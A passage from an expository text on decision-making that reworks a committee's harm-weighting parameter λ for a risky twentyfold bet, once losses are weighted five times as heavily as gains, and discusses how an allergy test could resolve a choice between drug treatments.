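The committee may still feel that staking Alice's finances on a twentyfold bet is reckless. If so, λ is not the source of the trouble. The example treats every dollar as equally valuable, though a debt of $2,000 could do far more damage to someone with $80 to invest than a gain of $2,000 would do good. If each dollar of debt counts five times as much as a dollar of gain, the expected harm of the bet rises to about 790, its expected utility falls to about 1,330, and the $10 trade is worth about 83. The choice now changes at

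λ = (1,330 − 83) / 790 ≈ 1.6.

This is well inside the committee's range, so its members have to either discuss λ or add a smaller bet to the list of options.

For treatment 2, trial results alone don't show exactly where the choice changes, but more research might make the argument about λ unnecessary. With a reliable test for the allergy, a doctor could give the drug to the 80% of patients who tolerate it and leave the others untreated. The drug would then harm nobody, 90% of patients would survive, and every member of the committee would make the same choice.
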